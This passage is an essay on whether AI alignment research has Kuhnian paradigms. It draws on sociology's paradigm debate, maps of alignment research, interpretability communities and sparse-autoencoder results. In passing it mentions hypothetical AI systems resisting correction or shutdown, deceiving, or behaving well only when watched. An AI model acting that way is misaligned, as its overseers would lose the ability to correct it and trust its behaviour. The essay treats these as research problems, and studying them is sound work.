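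In the main attack on Ritzer's exemplars, Eckberg and Hill used a test from Masterman, who had advised readers of Kuhn to ask what a paradigm does. To pass, a paradigm must help members of a group recognise and solve new problems. Eckberg and Hill credited Ritzer as the only sociological theorist they knew of who clearly separated the exemplar from the disciplinary matrix, but objected that he stopped observing the distinction as soon as he applied it. His paradigms covered the whole discipline, and they thought it naive to say that each had an exemplar when none supported a puzzle-solving tradition.

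In his 1978 article, Ritzer called theories and methods the two most important components of sociological paradigms, whereas for Kuhn exemplars mattered most. Ritzer also argued that structuralism, an approach from linguistics and anthropology, must be a serious candidate for a paradigm because a critic had attacked it so vigorously. But an attack shows only that an approach has rivals who take it seriously, not that anyone has solved a problem with it.

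Eckberg and Hill also found a contradiction in Ritzer's definition. He said that a paradigm was the broadest unit of consensus in a science, and also that it distinguished one scientific community, or even subcommunity, from another. But the broadest thing sociologists agree on would be something like a general scientific outlook, which all three of his groups presumably shared.

They did not examine Durkheim, Weber and Skinner individually. Weber's work on social action is a general account of what sociologists should explain and how, so it is closer to a shared model or value than to a solved problem. Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897) is a better candidate for a solved problem. In it, he argued that differences in suicide rates between groups, such as Protestants and Catholics, depend on how closely each group binds its members together. A sociologist could model a study of some other rate on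 this one. To make his case, Ritzer would have had to name that study instead of Durkheim's work in general, and show that people in the social facts group set up and solved new problems by treating them as similar to the one in *Suicide*.

Skinner is the strongest candidate of the three, because operant psychologists modelled new experiments on his work with rats and pigeons. The sociologists in Ritzer's third group, however, borrowed his ideas about reinforcement to discuss exchanges between people rather than learning to run his experiments, so a solved problem can be an exemplar for one community and only a source of inspiration for its neighbours.

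### What would have counted

Eckberg and Hill concluded that if sociology had exemplars, they were hard to find. They thought a real one would belong to a particular area of research, such as ethnic relations or how people form their political views, rather than cover the whole discipline. A community of researchers would have grown up around it and would use it to produce and solve puzzles, so that an outsider could see a line of research continuing over time.

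Eckberg and Hill mostly saw research modelled on nothing earlier, on a line of work that soon died out, or on the speculations of a single theorist. Sociologists had plenty of problems but few puzzles in Kuhn's sense. When a problem seemed important, sociologists used it as a standing point of dispute between perspectives instead of solving it. This matches Kuhn's description of a proto-science quite well, though Eckberg and Hill offered it largely as their impression of the literature and did not survey the specialties one by one. Two anonymous reviewers thought that research on status attainment, which studies how people come to have their education and jobs, already met Kuhn's standard. Eckberg and Hill declined to judge, but said it was at least the right kind of place to look.

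Eckberg and Hill also treated evidence of social ties much as Kuhn's 1969 account requires. In 1973, Nicholas Mullins had identified eight groups of sociological theorists, partly from records of the ties between them. Eckberg and Hill accepted that a paradigm requires a community and that such ties could help to confirm that one existed, but they denied that ties alone could show that its members shared an exemplar. They were less careful when they quoted with approval another writer's view that paradigms belong to fields such as heat, optics and mechanics. Kuhn had acknowledged ten years earlier that no community had specialised in heat, so that example repeats the mistake of inferring communities from the names of subjects.

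Their one positive example was research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that twenty dollars was a good enough excuse for lying, while the students paid one dollar reduced their discomfort by deciding that they had partly meant what they said.

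Other psychologists built on this. An experiment in 1965 found the opposite effect, with larger payments changing people's attitudes more. This was a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, since both results could hardly be right as they stood. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones proposed that the effect depended on whether people felt free to refuse. They had students write essays against their own opinions, and found that small payments changed attitudes more when the students had a choice, while large payments did when they had none. They had used the theory to explain an apparent failure, which astrologers could not do.

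This example also shows how hard it is to be sure. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported repeating a later experiment of the same kind in 39 laboratories, with nearly 5,000 participants. People who wrote an essay against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote on a neutral subject, but being free to refuse made no significant difference. So a community shared a model for decades, trained its students on it and solved what looked like puzzles, yet one of its standard results may not be reliable. Kuhn's condition of consistent success requires that solutions hold up, and Masterman would probably have insisted on this too, but Eckberg and Hill's four conditions do not require it.

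### Ritzer's answer and the problem of counting

In *A Metatheoretical Analysis of Socioeconomics*, Ritzer (1990) acknowledged that Eckberg and Hill had criticised him for using "paradigm" too loosely. He reported that many observers thought Kuhn had done his own work a disservice by narrowing the word to mean an exemplar, and found its truer meaning in the earlier, vaguer book. He noted that this leaves a writer a good deal of freedom. But economists and sociologists now annoyed him by applying the word to whole disciplines, groups of disciplines and small subfields. He said that it could not mean anything useful at all these levels, and suggested that it might be time for a moratorium on it.

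Ritzer was entitled to use the broad sense of "paradigm", which Kindi (2017) points out in *Paradigm* is still how most people understand the word. But the broad sense doesn't justify his exemplars, because he chose to name one for each paradigm, and an author's collected work is not a solved problem in either sense of "paradigm". It also doesn't settle how many paradigms there are. Eckberg and Hill listed twelve sets of authors who had divided sociology in at least ten fundamentally different ways. One writer described a single paradigm, based on a statistical technique, and another found eight and thought there might be more. Structural functionalism explains institutions by what they contribute to society, and conflict theory explains them by struggles between groups. Several of the writers treated these as rival paradigms, while Ritzer put both under social facts.

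Other sociologists tried to avoid the difficulty by talking about partial paradigms. Williams quotes a 1981 definition of a partial paradigm as an incomplete disciplinary matrix to which a significant number of people, but not the whole community, are committed. This definition makes sense only if the community is all of sociology. On Kuhn's later account, a school is itself a community, and its matrix can be complete even if other sociologists reject it.

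People who count broad perspectives can divide them as finely or as coarsely as they like, just as an analyst can get more or fewer clusters by changing the minimum number of co-citations. Ritzer could find three paradigms and Eckberg and Hill hardly any without disagreeing about the facts, because they were counting different things. Counting exemplars leaves much less freedom, because for each one the person counting has to identify a solved problem, the people who learned from it, and a later problem that they solved in the same way. A claim that AI alignment has three paradigms, or eight, would need the same evidence.

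## Which communities make up AI alignment

An alignment researcher can call the field preparadigmatic and still think its members agree about a good deal. Dovetail, a research group that works on agent foundations (the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimization exactly), writes on its page *Pre-paradigmatic* that people in AI safety broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm.

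If so, alignment is better off than optics before Newton, when each school gave most weight to different phenomena. But researchers may agree on the name of a problem and still disagree about what would solve it. For example, nearly everyone in the field would like AI systems to let their operators switch them off. One researcher may treat this as a mathematical problem about any agent with a goal, since an agent that has been switched off can't reach its goal. Another may treat it as a habit that developers can train and test.

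### What researchers conclude from the word

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, argues that because the field has no shared "frames", or ways of setting up its problems, researchers should put a lot of effort into explaining their own frames, tools and plans. He expects these discussions to spread ideas and eventually create a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this is misguided. On his reading of Kuhn, a paradigm is an approach that has proved itself by solving problems, so talking until researchers' frames converge on some average won't produce one. He thinks researchers should find out which problems others consider important and use their own frames to solve them. He suggested working on problems that matter to people in each of five clusters, which he identified by naming Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau.

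Kwa relies on a sentence in *Structure* about approaches that solve a few problems that "the group of practitioners" regards as acute. He takes the group to be the whole field, including people with rival approaches. That is a natural reading of the 1962 book, but on Kuhn's 1969 account the group could be a single school, whose best results might not interest anyone else. The history of electricity partly supports Kwa, because Franklin won people over by explaining the Leyden jar, a device that was striking whatever one's theory of electricity.

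But people have to understand a solution before it can impress them. Suppose a theorist proves that agents of a certain kind will always resist changes to their goals. An engineer who trains language models can't tell whether the proof matters until the theorist explains why a language model might be an agent of that kind. So following Kwa's advice requires following some of Wentworth's. Wentworth describes quite accurately how people write before a consensus, but Kuhn's histories give little reason to think that this writing produced one.

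Judging researchers by whether they impress other researchers is also risky when nobody can yet test the final product. Some alignment researchers have compared their field's way of judging people to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links it received from other highly ranked pages. A researcher counts as good if good researchers think so. Such a ranking could become stable even if nobody had learned much about alignment. Kwa's standard works best when a sceptic can check the result independently.

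Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment research produces knowledge, noticed that he usually classified new alignment work by its author and a few keywords. In computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, he seldom needed to know who had written a paper, because anyone with basic training in the field can recognize what kind of result it is. He called the groups in alignment "schools" and thought that each tended to be associated with a particular researcher or laboratory.

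Shimi did not want one school's paradigm to take over. He feared that a paradigm modelled on natural science would neglect applications, and that one built on a single definition of the problem would narrow the field too soon. He proposed a framework that covers all the schools, in which researchers define what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean, work out what the definitions imply, or look for solutions. Any proposed solution assumes something about both terms, and Shimi wanted authors to state those assumptions. Readers could then see that two results may not conflict if one author uses "AIs" to mean neural networks and the other uses it to mean ideal rational agents.

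One reader objected that persuading everyone to use this framework would make the field more paradigmatic. That is true in the broad sense of "paradigm", because the framework would become part of a shared disciplinary matrix, but it would not give anyone a solved problem to work from.

Dovetail and Wentworth assume that alignment has no paradigm, by which they mean shared concepts and methods. Kwa also thinks that no approach yet qualifies as a paradigm, though he recognises several groups with their own approaches. Shimi assumes that the field can have several paradigms and wants it to stay that way. On Kuhn's later account, Wentworth can be right about the field as a whole and Shimi about the groups within it, if those groups exist.

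Other researchers think Kuhn's terms mislead people about alignment. One complaint is that his account has little clear empirical support beyond the case histories in his book. Small had trouble deciding which changes in citations were revolutions, which gives this complaint some weight. Another is that physicists want to understand nature, while alignment researchers want to build something and already agree on what it should do. Agents may also turn out to be more like what biologists study than what physicists study, with no simple laws to discover. In that case, much of the hard work would come after researchers had learned to understand each other.

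The argument about building things is good, but bridge builders can check whether a bridge stands up. Alignment researchers agree that a very capable AI system should be good for humanity, yet they disagree about whether tests on today's systems show that a future one will be. The same critics suggest that Kuhn's ideas fit interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, better than they fit alignment as a whole. Interpretability is also small enough to study closely.

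### Maps based on what people write

Kuhn's procedure would start with who trains, reads and works with whom. Most maps of alignment start with what people write.

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) made one of the first automatic maps of alignment research. They collected about 3,000 articles, mainly from a preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers post their work. A language model turned each article's title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for articles on similar subjects. An algorithm called k-means then grouped the articles with similar numbers.

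With k-means, the analyst must choose the number of groups. Kirchner and colleagues used the "elbow method", trying several numbers and looking for the point after which adding groups barely improves the fit. Suppose the average distance between an article and the centre of its group is 100 with one group, 70 with two, 50 with three, 38 with four, 30 with five and 28 with six. Five would be a reasonable choice, because a sixth group reduces the distance by only 2. The levelling-off is often less clear in real data, and someone with a different purpose could reasonably choose another number.

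Kirchner and colleagues settled on five clusters, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives examples of the work in each. Agent alignment is about systems that act in an environment, usually after training by trial and error. Foundations is theoretical work. Tool alignment covers systems that do not act for themselves, such as classifiers and language models. It includes interpretability and "scalable oversight", or ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Value alignment is about learning what people prefer. The fifth cluster is AI governance.

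Kwa also listed five clusters, but they are not the same five. He gave only names, so the descriptions and matches below are approximate.

| Researcher named by Kwa | Known for | Nearest cluster in Kirchner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Mathematical theory of agents | Foundations |
| Dan Hendrycks | Robustness and safety benchmarks | Tool alignment |
| Paul Christiano | Learning from human preferences, and theories of oversight | Agent alignment, tool alignment and foundations |
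| Jan Leike | Training with human feedback, and oversight | Agent alignment, later tool alignment |
| David Bau | Interpretability | Tool alignment |

Most of Kwa's researchers would fall at least partly under tool alignment, and none would fall under governance. Soares is the only one who fits neatly in a cluster of his own. The division between tools and agents also works less well now that developers use language models as agents. Someone who tests whether a language model obeys its instructions during a long computer task would belong to both groups.

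*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the same study, reports that a few researchers wrote far more articles than the rest. A cluster may therefore strongly reflect the favourite subjects of a few prolific authors. The clusters also don't show whether the people in them train students together or send each other drafts.

The results of later reviews depend heavily on where the reviewer looks. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read 790 titles and abstracts from the main archive of computational linguistics and found that 497 were about alignment. The review analyses 281 of these by what each paper tries to align a model with. Because it covers a single discipline, it would not include a theorist who posts only on the Alignment Forum.

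*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) bases its account of the "dominant paradigm" of value in AI research on a sample of 94 papers, built from four starting papers with more than 1,000 citations each. All four had authors at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the papers deal mostly with training AI systems on human preferences. This is a sensible way to study an influential tradition, but it can't show how many traditions there are. Someone who started with four papers on agent foundations would probably have found a different paradigm.

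*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) covers 128 papers from a database search and another 44 from their bibliographies. Most of them either developed a technique or proposed a way of thinking about value alignment. Kuhn would expect many such proposals in a field still arguing about its foundations. We cannot tell from the count whether the people who proposed ways of thinking also used the techniques.

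### A map based on who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looked at co-authorship, which is much closer to the sort of evidence Kuhn wanted. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

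Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A pure ethics paper scored 0 and a pure safety paper scored 1, while a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Their author network included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

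Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one of the two groups. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a collaboration between the groups counts against each of them separately and only once in the total. For every such collaboration, the two percentages imply about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

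(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

The figures agree exactly, but only if every author belongs to one side or the other, and 51% of the 4,564 authors had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left these authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. If they left these authors out, the 83.1% excludes the people most likely to work across the divide.

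The method also creates some of the separation. Co-authors share papers, so they share keywords, and two people who always write together will get the same score whatever they think about ethics. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors and found that their result was very unlikely to arise by chance. But shuffling also removes the similarity that comes from sharing papers, so this check can't be used to measure how much of the 83.1% is due to shared papers.

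They also concluded that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. Of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of this dependence seems to come from a few people writing a great many papers, rather than from a divide between safety and ethics.

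The share of author pairs that are connected at all is better evidence for the divide. Of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, a real but not huge gap.

Roytburg and Miller chose their two groups in advance, so they could not discover whether safety itself contains several communities. They also left out preprints and forum posts. In a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research, so a conference map could miss much of the field. A study that included the forum and identified groups within the safety network without using keywords would be more useful here.

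### Seventy agendas

The most detailed recent map was made mainly by hand. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, a small team sorted about 800 links, mostly from the year to November 2025, into some 70 research agendas. The team used language models to filter and classify links, but then went through them itself. It also tried automatic clustering and found the results unimpressive.

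What holds an agenda together can be "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This combines things that Kuhn's procedure keeps apart. The agendas range from Anthropic's Circuits work, which the review calls very coherent, to "iterative alignment", or adjusting a model by further training until it behaves better, which it calls "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". By the review's rough estimate, iterative alignment occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time workers.

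Circuits researchers could probably say at once which community they belong to, as Kuhn expected of specialists. People who do iterative alignment may not think of themselves as a group, and iterative alignment looks more like a technique that teams at many companies use.

The review's categories change from year to year. In 2024, its main division was between controlling AI systems and understanding them. In 2025, it was between black-box work, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. The team also said it now relied less on the charisma of particular researchers and more on types of solution. Researchers had not regrouped into new communities in the meantime. The review is a good guide for finding research on a subject, but its 70 agendas should not be counted as separate schools.

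### The two meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability is a better-documented case of two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people use "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses. It can mean explaining a neural network's behaviour by causes inside it (the narrow technical sense), any study of a network's internals (the broad technical sense), work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community (the narrow cultural sense), or all interpretability research (the broad cultural sense).

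Their example of a causal mechanism is the induction head. Suppose a language model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B". Attention heads are parts of the model that let it use earlier text, and some of them work together to find an earlier "A" and identify what came after it. Researchers can test this explanation by interfering with the heads and checking whether the prediction changes. Observing only that the heads were active on repeated text would show a correlation.

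One sense can easily apply without another. For example, of three pieces of research, two might be by academics who study language and one by someone who came to interpretability through the alignment community.

| Sense | Linguist finds that a neuron is active on plural nouns | Linguist changes the neuron and the grammar changes | Alignment researcher finds that a neuron is active on lies |
|---|---|---|---|
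| Narrow technical | No | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the phrase in 2020, when he and his colleagues at OpenAI were studying networks that classify images. At the time, most interpretability research on images used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Olah wanted a name for the quite different work of finding out how the network reached its answer.

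Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been examining the insides of language models since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and was immediately popular. In 2021, members of Olah's team who had moved to Anthropic turned from studying image models to studying language models. Their approach had been new for image models, but NLP researchers already had similar aims and methods.

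Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability did not join the natural language processing (NLP) community. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether, because they thought AI might threaten human existence. From 2021, a training programme called ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) became an important route into the field. Until mid-2023, most of these researchers shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, while NLP researchers published at academic conferences. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the other group was growing, and popular guides for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often began the field's history in 2021.

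When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing old tools. It was also getting hard to say what made mechanistic work distinct. One example is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Neel Nanda's guide to the field counted the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with it, which used it to help edit facts stored in a model. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and attributed this to its culture and taste in research.

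Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by their lead authors' background and contacts. Authors counted as mechanistic if they had entered the field through the alignment or mechanistic community, and as NLP researchers if they had close ties to NLP's interpretability community. This roughly matches Kuhn's recommendation to identify communities before asking what their members share. It finds two groups, whose methods are much the same.

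NLP researchers made more use of linguistics and the theory of formal languages, while the mechanistic group was more interested in circuits, the small parts of a network that together perform a task. The groups also often had different reasons for doing the research. But neither had a theory of language models that the other had to reject, so they were not schools in Kuhn's sense. They worked on the same subject in parallel, partly because they didn't know about each other, so they were not specialists in different subjects either. Finding two communities therefore does not show that there are two paradigms, even when both study the same thing.

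Saphra and Wiegreffe count some of their own earlier papers as NLP work, and a mechanistic researcher might give a different account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash but includes the mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. It also claims that academics have not widely adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe had reported that NLP researchers were increasingly embracing it because it attracted students and money. Counting the word's use in conference papers over several years would help settle the disagreement.

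Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, responded to the confusion with a purely technical definition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out the definition's four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could prove false. By this definition, the alignment researcher who only finds a correlation is not doing mechanistic interpretability, while the linguist who changes a neuron may well be, depending on how complete the explanation is.

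Because the definition ignores who did the research, it is useful for judging research but not for identifying communities. The two groups have also become harder to separate. The 2025 annual review lists Olah under the agenda of reverse-engineering networks, with Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. Sorting people by training in 2021 would have put Olah and Belinkov in different communities, but sorting them by agenda in 2025 puts them in the same one.

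### Rivals or colleagues

One way to tell whether two groups are rivals is to imagine that one succeeds completely. If interpretability researchers could read a model's goals directly, developers would still need a way to give it better ones. Developers would also want to check the results of training, even if other researchers had found a reliable method. These groups divide the labour, and neither has to think the other is mistaken.

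Sometimes one group's plan works only if another group's worry is unfounded. Steering, for example, changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* entry on steering lists several conditions for its success. Among other things, progress must be fairly smooth, deception must be difficult for models, and models must not contain "mesa-optimisers", or learned processes that pursue goals of their own. Many people work on agent foundations because they doubt such assumptions. If the assumptions hold, much of that theoretical work may be unnecessary, but if they don't, steering may appear to work and then fail when it is needed.

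These plans conflict, but the people working on them may be less divided. The list contains what must be true for steering to succeed, and researchers who work on steering may not believe all of it. Someone could work on steering because it will help if the problem turns out to be easy, while hoping that somebody else is preparing for the harder case.

The deepest disagreement may be about evidence. Some researchers think that if developers can align systems just short of human ability, the same methods will probably work on more capable ones. Others think that success with weaker systems is almost no evidence about stronger ones, since a more capable system could behave well in tests only because it knew people were watching. The two sides could accept every measurement in an experiment and still disagree about whether the result was progress. Kuhn treated agreement on what counts as a solution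 as basic to puzzle-solving, so this disagreement is the best reason to think that alignment contains rival schools.

Most researchers probably fall somewhere between these positions, however, and it isn't clear that their views correlate with their training or contacts. An observer could test this by describing the same experiment to researchers from different agendas and asking each what it showed. If the answers varied as much within agendas as between them, the field would have a disagreement but no schools formed around it.

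Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page counts 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for the problem that an agent has reasons to resist correction or shutdown. These counts don't show whether the agendas for a problem are competing solutions or parts of the same one. The list of problems also comes from one view of the field, which the review calls "orthodox". A researcher who thinks that view is mistaken still has to appear under one of its headings or under none.

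The divide between safety and ethics is partly a split between rival schools and partly a competition for resources. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, safety researchers tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame social systems that reproduce old injustices. Ethics researchers also complain that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention away from harm happening now. That complaint alone would not make them a rival school, since a hospital's heart and cancer departments also compete for money.

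Suppose a bank's AI system turns down too many applicants from a poor district. A safety researcher may look for a better objective to train it on. An ethics researcher may ask why the bank automated the decision and whose interests it serves, and may not regard a better objective as a solution. They are rivals over what would solve the problem. But the ethics researcher could use the safety researcher's interpretability tools to find out how the system treats the district, and Roytburg and Miller recommend this kind of cooperation. So it makes more sense to ask whether two groups are rivals on a particular problem than in general.

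### Employers and people who move

Laboratories are an obvious but imperfect guide to schools. Their members meet every day and share models, computers and unpublished results, but people also change employers and take their research with them. The Circuits work began at OpenAI and continued at Anthropic under almost the same name. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. If Kwa had named his clusters after laboratories instead of people, one of them would have changed its name while its work stayed much the same.

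Employers also distort maps of co-authorship. A company paper with 40 authors creates 780 pairs of co-authors, while a forum post by three people creates three and a post by one person creates none. The 40 may include engineers, theorists and managers who have little in common except their employer. An analyst who counted pairs would see a very close community, and might miss a group of theorists who talk all week but publish alone. Some of the contacts Kuhn wanted to trace, such as who receives whose drafts, are now confidential.

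A laboratory can also influence people it does not employ. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers often take up whatever Anthropic has just published. In 2023, Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and many other researchers took up the method. They base their work on the same research as people at Anthropic whom they may never have met. Whether that research serves as an exemplar for them depends on what they have solved with the method.

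Many people also belong to several agendas at once. Pragmatic interpretability gives up the aim of explaining a whole network and uses simpler tools on immediate safety problems, while other researchers still want complete explanations. The 2025 review lists Lee Sharkey under both agendas, and Nanda under pragmatic interpretability and lie detection. If people can work on both kinds of interpretability at once, the two are probably not rival schools, as Spear argued about cognitive psychology and neuroscience.

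The lists of names in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety are weak evidence that the people on them are in contact with each other, though. Its *Pragmatic interpretability* entry also names the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both have presumably written something relevant, but they are unlikely to have worked closely with the others.

MATS may be a better guide to alignment's communities, because it gives people on different agendas a similar introduction to the field. Kuhn treats similar training as one mark of a community, so alignment may be one broad community with specialties inside it, as physics is. Because the programme pairs newcomers with mentors, an observer could also use it to look for schools. People trained by the same mentor may well form a school if they still approach new problems in the same way after joining different companies. If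 they soon come to work like their new colleagues, the company is more likely to be the community.

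## Whether alignment communities have exemplars

Shared mentors and employers can only suggest that a group has an exemplar. Showing that it has one requires the evidence that Ritzer's paradigms lacked. An active group should also be able to name a problem that it now expects to solve by following its exemplar. Kuhn did not require outsiders to accept the exemplar, but their opinion is a useful check on groups that are too easily satisfied with their own work.

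Mechanistic interpretability is a good place to start, because its researchers have published their disappointments as well as their successes.

### Curve detectors as a model solution

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They claimed that some of its neurons detect curves, each in a different orientation, and gave seven arguments for this. The images they generated to excite such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. The neuron responded to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines, and when they rotated a picture of a curve, the neuron for the next orientation gradually took over. They read the neuron's incoming connections and found that it combines simpler line and curve detectors. They also found that later neurons use it to detect shapes such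 as circles. Finally, they set the connections by hand, following their explanation, and got a curve detector that behaved much like the original.

The handmade detector is the most convincing evidence, because a badly wrong explanation would probably have produced something that did not detect curves. Olah and colleagues admitted they could not explain many of the smaller connections.

They also pointed out that none of the seven arguments was specific to curves. With small changes, all of them would work on neurons the team had not expected to exist. These neurons detect fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Kuhn thought people use exemplars in this way, adapting the reasoning from one case to another.

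Other researchers applied the approach to language models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, proposed what each group of heads did, and tested this by interfering with the heads. They copied the plan of explaining a behaviour by small parts of the network and then changing those parts to check, though not all seven arguments, since rotating a curve has no counterpart in a sentence.

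### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah and colleagues had already met the main obstacle in 2020. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can interpret it. They suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, and called this superposition.

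In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only two when the features were usually present, but when they were usually absent it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then caused a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) on its two neighbours and a negative reading on the other two. The network could subtract a little from every reading and ignore anything below zero, so the errors did little harm unless several features occurred at once.

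Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. An autoencoder of this kind takes the activity x at some point in a network, which is a list of numbers, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, which should correspond to one feature. Each z is the strength of that feature, and most are zero at any one time. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x. In 2023, researchers used the method on small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, researchers extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

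To keep most of the strengths at zero, the original method penalises their total, and this creates a problem. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength a. Training then looks for the z that makes this as small as possible:

(a − z)² + λz

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so if a is 1 and λ is 0.2, the autoencoder's estimate is 0.9. It underestimates the strength of every active feature, which researchers call shrinkage. They blamed the penalty rather than concluding that sparse features were an illusion, and designed autoencoders that avoid it, for instance by limiting how many features can be active at once. Kuhn would have recognised this as puzzle-solving, since the researchers knew roughly what a solution would look like and had good reason to expect one.

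### The doubts of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can improve sparse autoencoders without showing that they work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for "Einstein" could be a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggested that researchers might choose an autoencoder size that suits the task. The number of features then depends partly on the analyst, just as the number of communities on a citation map depends on the minimum count.

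In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways the training examples did not cover. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to labelled examples, was nearly perfect. A probe using one autoencoder feature failed even on the training examples. Probes using about 20 features learned the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new disguises. The team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders, although they had helped it find accidental patterns in its data.

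Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on that last task with simpler methods. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had repeatedly believed promising results at first, but the sparse autoencoders' advantage disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

The most worrying test so far concerns the measurements themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, three of the designs accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the features; one found only three. The fourth design found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in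 real networks, the fourth found 43% and the other three found 7–9%.

They then compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions in which they had fixed or restricted some parts at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 for making precise changes to a model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

The version that came closest on interpretability was only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues let each of its directions move up to about 37 degrees from a random start, which leaves considerable room for learning. The result still shows that the usual scores barely distinguish a fully trained autoencoder from a heavily restricted one. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, had warned that young fields do not know which summary numbers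 to trust.

Sparse autoencoders still have defenders. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the bad results mostly come from using autoencoders on concepts researchers already had in mind, and that their strength is finding concepts nobody was looking for. Others are still refining the method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in getting the same features from repeated training runs, but describes the result as far from perfect. The theoretical text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists as an open question under what conditions an autoencoder's features are unique.

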